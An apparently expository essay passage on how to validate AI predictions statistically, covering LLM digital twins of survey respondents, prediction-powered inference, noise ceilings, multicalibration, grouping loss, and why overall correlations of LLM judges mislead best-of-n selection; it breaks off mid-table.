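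*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in each condition, then predicted the effects by comparing those answers across conditions. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The team's earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 over 476 effects. The correlation remained high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results cannot explain it.

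Correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. This is consistent with the original correlation coming partly from differences between experiments, although megastudies may be harder to predict for other reasons. The simulations still predicted the megastudy results about as well as pooled expert forecasts did.

GPT-4 also exaggerated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an academic at the Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. This doesn't matter to a researcher choosing which of several messages to test, but a researcher who used a doubled effect to set a study's sample size would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed.

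*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults using their survey answers and two-hour interviews with an AI voice interviewer. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. Across five published experiments, the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large, compared with 8.2 times when the model knew only each person's demographics.

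### Comparing twins with their own people

Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with the person it was meant to represent. The table shows how often each simulation picked that person's exact answer to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
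| Model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy in predicting a person's answers by how consistently that person gives the same answers when asked again. The best simulation scores 92% on this measure, but predicting the most common answer for everybody already scores 75%. A better measure is how much of the gap between 75% and 100% a simulation covers. A simulation based on demographics covers 5% of that gap, one based on the interview covers half, and one based on both the interview and the survey covers two thirds.

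The best simulation captured real information about individuals. In a further test on 200 people, it agreed with the person it simulated on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation, not based on any particular person, on 64%. When the model had only demographics, its simulation agreed more with the generic one (75%) than with the person (61%).

The extra information didn't help with economic games, in which people divided or risked real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

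Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published a similar dataset in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions, which took each person about two and a half hours over four rounds. GPT-4.1-mini was given most of a person's answers and predicted the rest, which came from 16 experiments on biases in judgment and a pricing study. Its accuracy was 71.72%, and random answers scored 59.17%. When people repeated the tasks two weeks later, their accuracy was 81.72%, which is a rough noise ceiling.

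Random answers are a weak baseline because they ignore even the typical answer. Zhang and Ma (2026) reran the test with other models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and separated Cronbach's two kinds of knowledge. Accuracy was again between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across questions for one person were medium to large, but correlations across people for one question were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

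*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive test. In 19 preregistered studies, 1,784 of the original participants answered new questions, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a particular article. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions. For comparison, it also answered them with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no personal information.

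| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None; random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using five hundred answers improved the twins' accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographics, which was not statistically significant. The correlation improved more, so the twins were somewhat better at ranking people than at predicting their actual answers.

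Even part of the 0.197 may have nothing to do with individuals. A model with no personal information reached 0.080 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version, just as the shuffled simulation still reflected who had read the recycling message.

The twins' averages also missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error one would expect from asking only eight to ten people.

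To test whether the language model or the information was at fault, the team trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on other participants' answers to each new question, using the same 500 answers as the twins for input. Even when XGBoost was trained on 650 people, its correlation with the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers therefore seem to contain only limited information about the new questions, at least for methods like these. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of one trained on only about 75.

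Park and colleagues' better results may be due mainly to the questions they asked. Their interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, even though the team had removed questions that repeated the interview. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations, where a person's history is less informative. The two studies also used different models, but replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the twins.

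### How many people a twin can replace

Companies that sell digital twins usually promise that clients will need fewer real respondents. A researcher can test this promise with *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher surveys n real people and obtains predictions from digital twins for them and for N other people who are not surveyed.

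Suppose 200 people rate a policy at 55 on average, but their twins rate it at 60. The twins of 10,000 other people from the same population average 62. The twins were 5 points too high where the researcher could check them, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 5 = 57. The full formula adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the N others) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) over the n people surveyed

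With λ = 0, this is the average of the real answers, and with λ = 1 it is the calculation above. If every twin's answer is 20 points too high, the error raises the first average and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels. A twin can therefore be useful even if its answers are badly biased.

The method reduces the number of respondents needed only if the predictions contain information about individuals. When N is very large, the average prediction for the others has almost no sampling error, so the remaining uncertainty comes from variation in (answer − λ × prediction) among the n people surveyed. If predictions and answers have a correlation of ρ, the best choice of λ reduces the variance of this quantity to 1 − ρ² times the variance of the answers. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of people in it, so the researcher can get the same precision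 with a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original sample. The sample can therefore shrink by at most a fraction ρ², or by ρ² / (1 + n/N) when there are fewer simulated people.

If the correlation (ρ) between the twins' answers and the real people's answers were 0.9, a study would need 81 fewer human participants in every 100. At 0.5 it would need 25 fewer, and at 0.2 only four fewer. Shuffling the twins' answers reduces ρ to about zero, so the twins would no longer reduce the number of participants needed, even if the simulated average were perfect.

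In an experiment, ρ has to measure how well the twins predict differences between individuals, apart from the effect of the treatment. Wang and colleagues therefore correlated the *residuals*, the deviations of real and simulated answers from their own condition's averages. They did this for 12 comparisons that they reconstructed from the Twin-2K-500 data. The table gives five of them, with effects in standard deviations.

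| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation of residuals | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Price demanded or offered | 1.682 | 1.351 | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| Myside bias | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance | 0.224 | −0.040 | 0.260 | 6.7% |
| Sunk cost | −0.620 | 0.908 | 0.000 | 0.0% |

The framing experiment tests whether people take more risks when a problem describes losses instead of gains. The twins reproduced this effect well, but their answers gave almost no information about which people would take the risk. In the proportion dominance experiment, which tests how heavily people weigh proportions, the twins' answers gave the most information about individuals but got the direction of the effect wrong. Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028, and only two correlations exceeded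 0.10.

Wang and colleagues then considered a hypothetical study that had recruited 90% of its planned participants and used twins to make up for the missing 10%. This requires a correlation of at least √0.10, or 0.316, which none of the experiments reached. In 500 simulated attempts for each experiment at its actual size, the twins never made up the shortfall. With a planned sample of only 128, they appeared to do so in 17.8% of attempts for proportion dominance, but only because the correlation happened to be higher in those samples than in the full data.

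These twins came from GPT-4.1-mini, and newer models may do better. The team tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on a study of how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222. The largest saving for any model was 6.9%, under favourable assumptions. The team chose this study because party membership matters to the answers, but they calculated correlations within each party, so knowing a person's party could not raise the correlations on its own.

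Savings could be much larger on ordinary attitude questions. Park and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.64 between their best simulations and the attitudes assumed to lie behind people's answers to survey questions with ordered options. If that held for the answers to a new question, the saving could approach 41%, but the correlation with answers themselves is probably lower. The researchers paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, which makes sense only if they use the same twins for many later questions.

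Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between real participants and predictions. Calculating this split requires an estimate of ρ, so some real people must answer the same question as their twins.

### When the population is the target

A silicon sample, a set of survey responses simulated by a language model, can still be useful to a pollster if its overall percentages are right. Shuffling the answers among the simulated respondents would not change those percentages, so the shuffled sample would be just as useful for this purpose.

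*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a simulator that uses no interviews or individual training records and runs on a laptop. On opinion surveys of kinds covered in its training, about 6% of simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than two models accessed through a provider's servers. On new questions, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for those models. Using the previous year's survey as a baseline would be more useful than measuring correlation across individuals, which is the wrong test for this simulator. Forecasts of a chatbot's misbehaviour likewise need to be compared with its predecessor's rates.

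The best predictions for individuals can be a poor simulation of the population. If the available information has a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary half as much as the answers do, because they stay close to the average when the evidence is weak. A pollster using them would see too few people with strong opinions. Adding random noise until the spread is right would fix the distribution but lower the correlation to 0.25. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. This makes the twins a less accurate simulation of the population, but it is not by itself evidence that they predict individuals poorly.

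Accurate individual predictions don't guarantee accurate treatment effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment testing 11 ways to encourage action on climate change. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as standard regressions, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100 compared with 23 to 24. But their estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

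Most of a 25-point error in predicting individuals comes from differences between people, so a model can badly misestimate an intervention's effect without raising that error much. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best predicted individuals in the control group, estimates of the treatment effect became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Researchers who want to estimate treatment effects should therefore validate the model's predictions of those effects.

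Information about smaller groups can improve a population estimate. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of a population supports a policy, but that 70% of people under 40 and 40% of everyone else support it. If 40% of the population is under 40, the group estimates imply 52% support overall (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40%), which contradicts the direct estimate of 60%. In July 2026, *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reported that frontier models often produce inconsistent estimates like these. When the models simulated people, combined estimates from finer groups were often closer to real human data than the models' direct estimates. The paper calls this pattern the macro fallacy.

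A pollster who needs only the total may do better by simulating many groups and adding up their results, weighted by group size. The simulation doesn't have to match individuals, since shuffling answers within a group leaves the group's average unchanged. But it must get the differences between groups right, so shuffling answers across the whole population before weighting the groups could make the total wrong.

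When simulated people influence one another, the overall outcome can depend on which individuals the model gets right. Suppose a rumour spreads through a town only if its best-connected resident repeats it. A model that correctly predicts the percentage of residents who would repeat the rumour can still be wrong about whether it spreads if it is wrong about that resident. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review 74 recent studies of language models in social simulation and warn that small errors in individual agents can grow as the agents interact. They consider such simulations useful for games and for exploring hypotheses, but not for precise forecasts such as election results.

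## Is weak agreement on single cases a failure or just noise?

Suppose an agent solves a task in 70% of its attempts, and no information available beforehand shows which attempts will succeed. The best forecast is then 70% for every attempt. Its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which comes entirely from the randomness of the outcomes, and its within-task AUROC is 0.5 because every attempt gets the same forecast.

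A forecaster with no information to separate the attempts who says 90% before half of them and 50% before the rest, to look more discerning, worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25.

People who validate averages therefore consider it unfair to demand accuracy on single cases. Their critics reply that "random" may only mean that the predictor missed something. Either side can be right about the same task, depending on what information the forecaster has. Suppose that after ten turns the agent has reproduced the bug in half of its attempts. The attempts where it has done so succeed 90% of the time and the others 50%, so the overall rate is still 70%. A monitor that reads the first ten turns can predict 90% or 50% for each attempt, which gives a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.74. An AUROC of 0.5, the best possible before the run starts, would at that point mean that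 the monitor had missed useful information in those turns.

### Noise ceilings

Randomness in the outcomes limits how well any predictor can score, and this limit, called the noise ceiling, can be low. Suppose an agent's success rates on many tasks average 50% and have a variance of 0.04. The outcome of a single run has a variance of 0.25, and differences between tasks account for only 16% of that. With one run per task, even predictions that matched every task's true success rate would have a correlation of only √0.16, or 0.40, with the outcomes.

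Averaging n runs reduces the random part of the variance from 0.21 to 0.21/n. The *reliability* of the averages is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between tasks, and the ceiling for a correlation is its square root:

| Runs per task | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

An evaluator can estimate reliability by running every task ten times, repeating all the runs, and correlating the two sets of averages. A predictor can score higher than the agreement between repeats, because the second set is noisy too. If a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time, their answers on two occasions match only 68% of the time, but a predictor that always says yes is right 80% of the time. The repeated answers in the digital twin studies are therefore a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit.

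A *parametric bootstrap* estimates the ceiling by simulation. The evaluator treats the measured rates as the true ones, simulates a new set of runs from them, and correlates the simulated rates with the originals. The average correlation over many simulations is the estimate. This simple version somewhat overestimates the ceiling, because measured rates are more spread out than true ones. With ten runs per task in the example, it would give about 0.87 instead of 0.81.

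Blandfort and Pawar used a parametric bootstrap in their study of models' predictions about themselves. They also dropped combinations of model and evaluation where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank. This rule depends only on measured behaviour, so it cannot favour one prediction method over another.

### Reading a score divided by its ceiling

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a *correction for attenuation*, which estimates what a correlation would be without measurement noise:

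corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of predictions × reliability of outcomes)

Dividing by the ceiling corrects only for noise in the outcomes. That is usually the right choice, because noise in the predictions is part of the predictor's error. If a language-model judge gives a different score each time it is run on the same answer, a user who runs it once gets a noisy score.

Suppose a predictor has a correlation of 0.36 with single runs and the ceiling is 0.40. Dividing 0.36 by 0.40 gives 0.90, an estimate of the predictor's correlation with the tasks' true success rates. It predicts difficulty well, but its correlation with single runs is still 0.36. Dividing by a low ceiling also magnifies uncertainty, so a margin of error of 0.10 around the 0.36 becomes 0.25 around the 0.90.

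In Blandfort and Pawar's study, noise was not the main reason the models' self-predictions were weak. When shown the exact test questions, models reached a median of only 0.27 of the ceiling, while the average behaviour of other models reached 0.69.

A ceiling calculated from repeated runs treats all variation among runs of the same task as noise. This is reasonable for a predictor that sees only the task, but for a monitor that reads the run, it hides the failure the evaluator wants to detect. Outcomes on the 70% task look like pure chance by this method, even though the first ten turns of a run contain information about the outcome.

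### Attempts that could go either way

Repeated attempts can show whether a model's success on a problem is partly random. Bulut took 148 cases in which a small model had succeeded in one to three of four attempts from the same starting point, and ran four more attempts for each. Over all eight attempts, 55 cases had at most two successes, 38 had at least six, and the other 55 had three to five.

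Choosing cases with mixed results makes later totals look mixed too, so the four new attempts alone are better evidence. They again included both successes and failures in 58% of the cases, which could not happen if every case either always succeeded or always failed. This doesn't mean that most cases had success rates close to 50%, because a case with a true success rate of 20% would also give mixed results in four attempts 59% of the time.

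The success rate also depends on the token limit. Among problems that the models did not solve almost at once, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 79% with a limit of 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12%. The chance that Ministral-3 will solve a particular problem is therefore defined only for a given limit.

### One case, several probabilities

To estimate the probability of a single event, we have to count how often it happens in some group of similar cases, but every case belongs to many groups. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

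*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a well-known puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

The answer can be worked out from these numbers. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one person must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the question would still be open. The extra information replaces all three probabilities with zero rather than showing that one of them was correct.

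Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't help, because we still have to decide which facts should determine the belief.

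*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) uses the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate in other exams, the failure rate of other students in statistics, or his own failure rate over many attempts at statistics. All three are defensible, and they usually differ. The equivalents in AI evaluation are a model's average over all tasks, the average of all models on one task, and this model's rate on this task.

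The last of these looks like the true risk, but Dawid points out that each failure might damage Karl's confidence and so change the rate. Evaluators can avoid this problem because a model restarted from the same state has no memory of earlier attempts. They still have to choose the token limit, prompt wording and other settings.

Dawid concludes that an individual risk makes sense only relative to a stated body of information, and writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things". Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, but looking at only the odd days shows that the forecasts are wrong. Dawid's strictest test requires forecasts to be calibrated in every group that can be identified from the available information. If two forecasters pass it using the same information, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. But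 changing a finite number of forecasts would not affect the result, so the test never determines the probability of any single case. There is also no method that can guarantee forecasts that pass the test.

An evaluator who asks for accuracy on single runs should therefore say what the predictor was allowed to see.

### Reconciling two forecasters

If a case has no unique probability, two equally good forecasters might disagree about almost every case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that they cannot keep disagreeing this widely if both accept the same data. The cases where their forecasts differ widely form a group on which at least one forecaster must be wrong, and the data can show which.

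For example, suppose two monitors disagree on 200 of 1,000 runs. The first gives each of those runs an 80% chance of success, and the second gives each a 40% chance. If half of the 200 succeed, the first monitor is 30 points too high and the second is 10 points too low. The procedure corrects the larger error first, by subtracting 30 points from the first monitor's forecasts on these runs. This improves its Brier score over all runs by the group's share times the squared correction, or 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. If the remaining 10-point gap is still too large, the procedure then raises the second monitor's forecasts to 50%.

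When the disagreements go both ways, the procedure handles the runs that the first monitor rates higher separately from those that the second rates higher, so the disagreements cannot cancel out. Every correction lowers a Brier score, which cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end.

The journal version of *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) estimates that making two forecasters agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, if their initial Brier scores are at most 0.1. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on how much is known about each one, but they must be new cases that neither forecaster was trained on.

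Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees that predictions agree, but not that they are true. We cannot tell from outcomes alone whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or the rainy days were chosen at random in advance. Two monitors could also agree on 70% for every run because both ignored the first ten turns.

They also discuss Kasey, an imaginary person among the few percent for whom the forecasts still disagree. The theorem does not resolve Kasey's case. But because there are few such people, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. A developer could do the same with runs on which two good monitors disagree.

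### Calibration in many overlapping groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard between checking the overall average and checking each single case. A predictor is *multicalibrated* for a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated within each group, up to a permitted error α.

In the earlier example, suppose a monitor gives all 100 runs of the task a 70% chance of success after ten turns:

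| Group | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Started in the morning | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Started in the afternoon | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Agent has reproduced the bug | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Agent has not reproduced the bug | 50 | 25 (50%) |

The monitor is calibrated overall and for both times of day, but not for the other two groups. Changing its forecasts for those groups to 90% and 50% improves its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, so an evaluator who lists only times of day would miss the problem.

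After seeing the outcomes, anyone can find a group that did better than predicted, such as all the runs that succeeded. To distinguish cases where the predictor missed something from cases where the group was just lucky, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count only groups that someone could have identified from the available data. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, and it rains at those rates. The first city's mayor couldn't fairly complain that its sunny days got worse forecasts than the other city's sunny days, because nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance.

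The number of cases needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups is cheap, since going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement. Precision is expensive, because halving α multiplies it by about 45. Checking a single group costs much less. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 cases from the group, or 7,700 runs in total if the group makes up 5% of them.

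### Simulated outcomes that pass for real ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same idea as a comparison between real and simulated outcomes. For each case, we simulate an outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the predicted probability. A test then takes the case with either its real or its simulated outcome and outputs yes or no. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a set of tests if, for every test in the set, the probability of a yes differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

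In the example, 45 of the 100 real runs pass the test "the agent reproduced the bug and then succeeded". If the monitor assigns every run a 70% chance of success, about 35 of the 100 simulated runs pass. The pass rates differ by 0.10, so the monitor fails for any ε below 0.10.

The standard becomes stricter as the tests get more access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival. The board might see only patients and outcomes, or it might also see the predictions, query the program about new patients, or read its code. If the board sees the predictions but has no further access, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. If it can query the program or read its code, meeting the standard can require a far more complex predictor. Dwork and colleagues treat this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a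 program instead of giving them only its past predictions.

This approach also changes what counts as noise. Suppose every outcome is fully determined, with half of the cases certain to succeed and half certain to fail, but no feasible computation can tell them apart. The best feasible forecast is then 50% for every case. A later predictor with more computing power might do better on the same data, so a ceiling based on today's best monitor may not be permanent.

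### Error hidden behind a single score

*Grouping loss* measures how much a predictor loses by giving the same score to cases with different chances. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition that applies to any strictly proper score:

expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, averaged over scores. When the monitor gives every run a score of 70%, its calibration loss is 0. The true chances are 90% and 50%, each 20 points from 70%, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The other 0.17 is irreducible if every run's true chance is one of those two values. This split can't be worked out from the total of 0.21 alone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues similarly note that an excellent forecaster and a poor one can both have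 a Brier score of 0.15.

Nobody can observe the true probabilities, but an evaluator can find a lower limit for the grouping loss by dividing cases with similar scores into subgroups and measuring how much their success rates differ. Dividing the runs by time of day gives a limit of 0, and dividing them by whether the agent reproduced the bug gives 0.04. A better division might give a higher limit. The evaluator has to subtract the differences expected by chance and those created by putting unequal scores into the same bin. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, especially on data unlike their training data.

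Researchers now apply these ideas to language models' confidence in their own answers. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) estimates grouping loss from differences in error rate between subgroups of answers with the same confidence. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) defines the lost information relative to a declared set of facts about each answer, much as Dawid's definition of risk requires. It also notes that recalibration can increase grouping loss if it merges different scores. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) extends multicalibration to predictors that take a model's reasoning into account.

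Models' confidence ratings can be too high for some groups of tasks and too low for others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Lowering every rating by the average error would make the ratings for the easiest tasks worse. Anyone repeating this test should measure difficulty with a separate set of answers. If the same answers are used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, tasks the model got wrong by bad luck will be counted as hard, and the model will look overconfident on them.

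### Was the information missing, or did the predictor miss it?

No test of a single forecaster's record can prove that the forecaster states the true probabilities. Roth and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Alvaro Sandroni that if a test is certain to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who doesn't know them can pass it too. Comparing two forecasters is more informative. If the second does better on new cases with the same inputs, the first has missed useful information in those inputs. If nobody finds a better forecaster, the inputs may contain no more useful information, or the search may have missed it.

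One way to search is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. A forecast of 70% implies an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 for every run. In the example, the average penalty is 0.13 when the agent has reproduced the bug and 0.29 when it has not, so a second model that learns this difference can predict the penalty more accurately than the monitor does. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) tested such models on data that included loan defaults and bank marketing. The second models did better when the original predictor was further from multicalibrated, and on groups where its calibration was worse.

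Changing either the predictor or its inputs helps explain why agreement on single cases is weak. If a stronger predictor does better with the same inputs, the first one missed information they contained. If several strong predictors all do poorly until they get more inputs, the original inputs probably contained little useful information.

Evaluators of AI agents can often test this more directly by saving a run and continuing it many times. Suppose they save several runs of the 70% task after ten turns and continue each one 20 times. If the first ten turns make no difference, the success rates will vary around 70% by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If reproducing the bug matters as much as in the example, the rates will cluster around 90% and 50%.

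Bulut used this kind of sampling on partial solutions to maths problems. In each of nine exactly matched comparisons, continuing Ministral-3's partial solution succeeded more often than starting again with the same total number of tokens, by a median of 31 percentage points. The comparisons covered cases where late continuations had already done well, so the typical advantage is probably smaller. But the results show that the chance of success can change a lot during an attempt.

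If the continuations of different runs all succeed about equally often, no monitor can separate those runs at that point, and the engineer should wait for later turns before deciding whether to stop one. If the success rates differ widely and the monitor still has an AUROC near 0.5, the monitor is missing real differences between the runs. A better monitor might detect them, though they may lie in details of the saved state that no practical monitor can read.

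## What a reported correlation guarantees about a decision

In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a language-model judge chooses which one the user sees. This choice depends only on how the judge compares answers to the same prompt, but developers often validate the judge with a single correlation over all answers to all prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a judge with a respectable overall correlation improves the choice.

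The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference quality scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best answer would have achieved. GPT-5 found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing.

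### Prompt effects and ties

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With these shares, the between/within identity for correlations gives

0.47 = 0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27

where 0.53 is the correlation between the prompts' average scores. Agreement within prompts contributes only 0.06 to the total. If the judge had no idea which of the four answers was better, the overall correlation would still be 0.41.

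In the idealised case where quality and scores both follow a bell curve and never tie, the within-prompt correlation equals the share of the possible gain captured by choosing the highest-scoring answer. With a correlation of 0.27, an answer that scores one standard deviation above its prompt's average is, on average, 0.27 standard deviations better than average in quality. The highest of four scores and the highest of four quality values are typically the same number of standard deviations above their averages, so choosing the highest-scoring answer captures 27% of the possible gain.

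Landesberg attributes much of the difference between 27% and the actual 21% to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. At least two answers tied for the top score on about 99% of prompts, so the choice between them was usually random.

In another test on 7,000 pairs, showing the judge both answers together and asking which was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the judge's separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge almost always chose an answer in the direct comparison, and 78.5% of these choices were right. The judge could therefore often tell the answers apart even when it had scored them the same. Both gains are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

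The improvement did not carry over when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the gain this way, compared with 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 also did worse with pairs in a pilot of 40 prompts. A developer should therefore test a judging method with the number of answers it will choose from.

### Comparing judges by their overall correlation

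Five judges scored answers to the same 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation is a good guide to how much each judge gains, but it swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini in the ranking. The overall correlation puts all five judges in the right order, so it would have been enough here for choosing among judges tested on identical answers.

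The overall correlation is much less useful for comparing results from different sets of answers. Adding one deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test raised it from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar answers. In a pilot with four answers from a single model, a common setup for best-of-n, the overall correlation was 0.70 but the judge captured only 2% of the gain. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the 2% is a rough estimate.

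A developer can also raise the overall correlation without changing any choices. Landesberg rescaled the judges' scores, preserving their order, to match the reference scores more closely. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left the captured gain almost unchanged.

Accuracy on pairs of answers has a similar weakness. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy was related to how much was lost by relying on its scores, but models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different losses. The relationship was stronger for best-of-n selection than for training a model on the scores.

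### How much a choice can lose

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, asks how bad a choice could be if we know only the published statistic. The paper covers simulators, translation metrics, judges and other predictors that stand in for real tests. A validation study runs the real test for K systems on T tasks, gets the predictor's score for every system on every task, and reports how well the two sets of results agree.

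*Routing* means using the predictor to choose a system for each task, just as best-of-n uses it to choose an answer for each prompt. *Deployment* means choosing one system for all tasks, based on its average score. The *regret* of either decision is how far its real success rate falls below that of the best available choice. A statistic's *guarantee* is the largest regret that any predictor with that value or better could cause.

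In an example with three systems and three tasks, Viola compares three predictors:

| Predictor | Overall correlation | Tasks given the best system | Routing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 | 2 of 3 | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0 of 3 | 20 points |
| 3 | 0.171 | 3 of 3 | 0 points |

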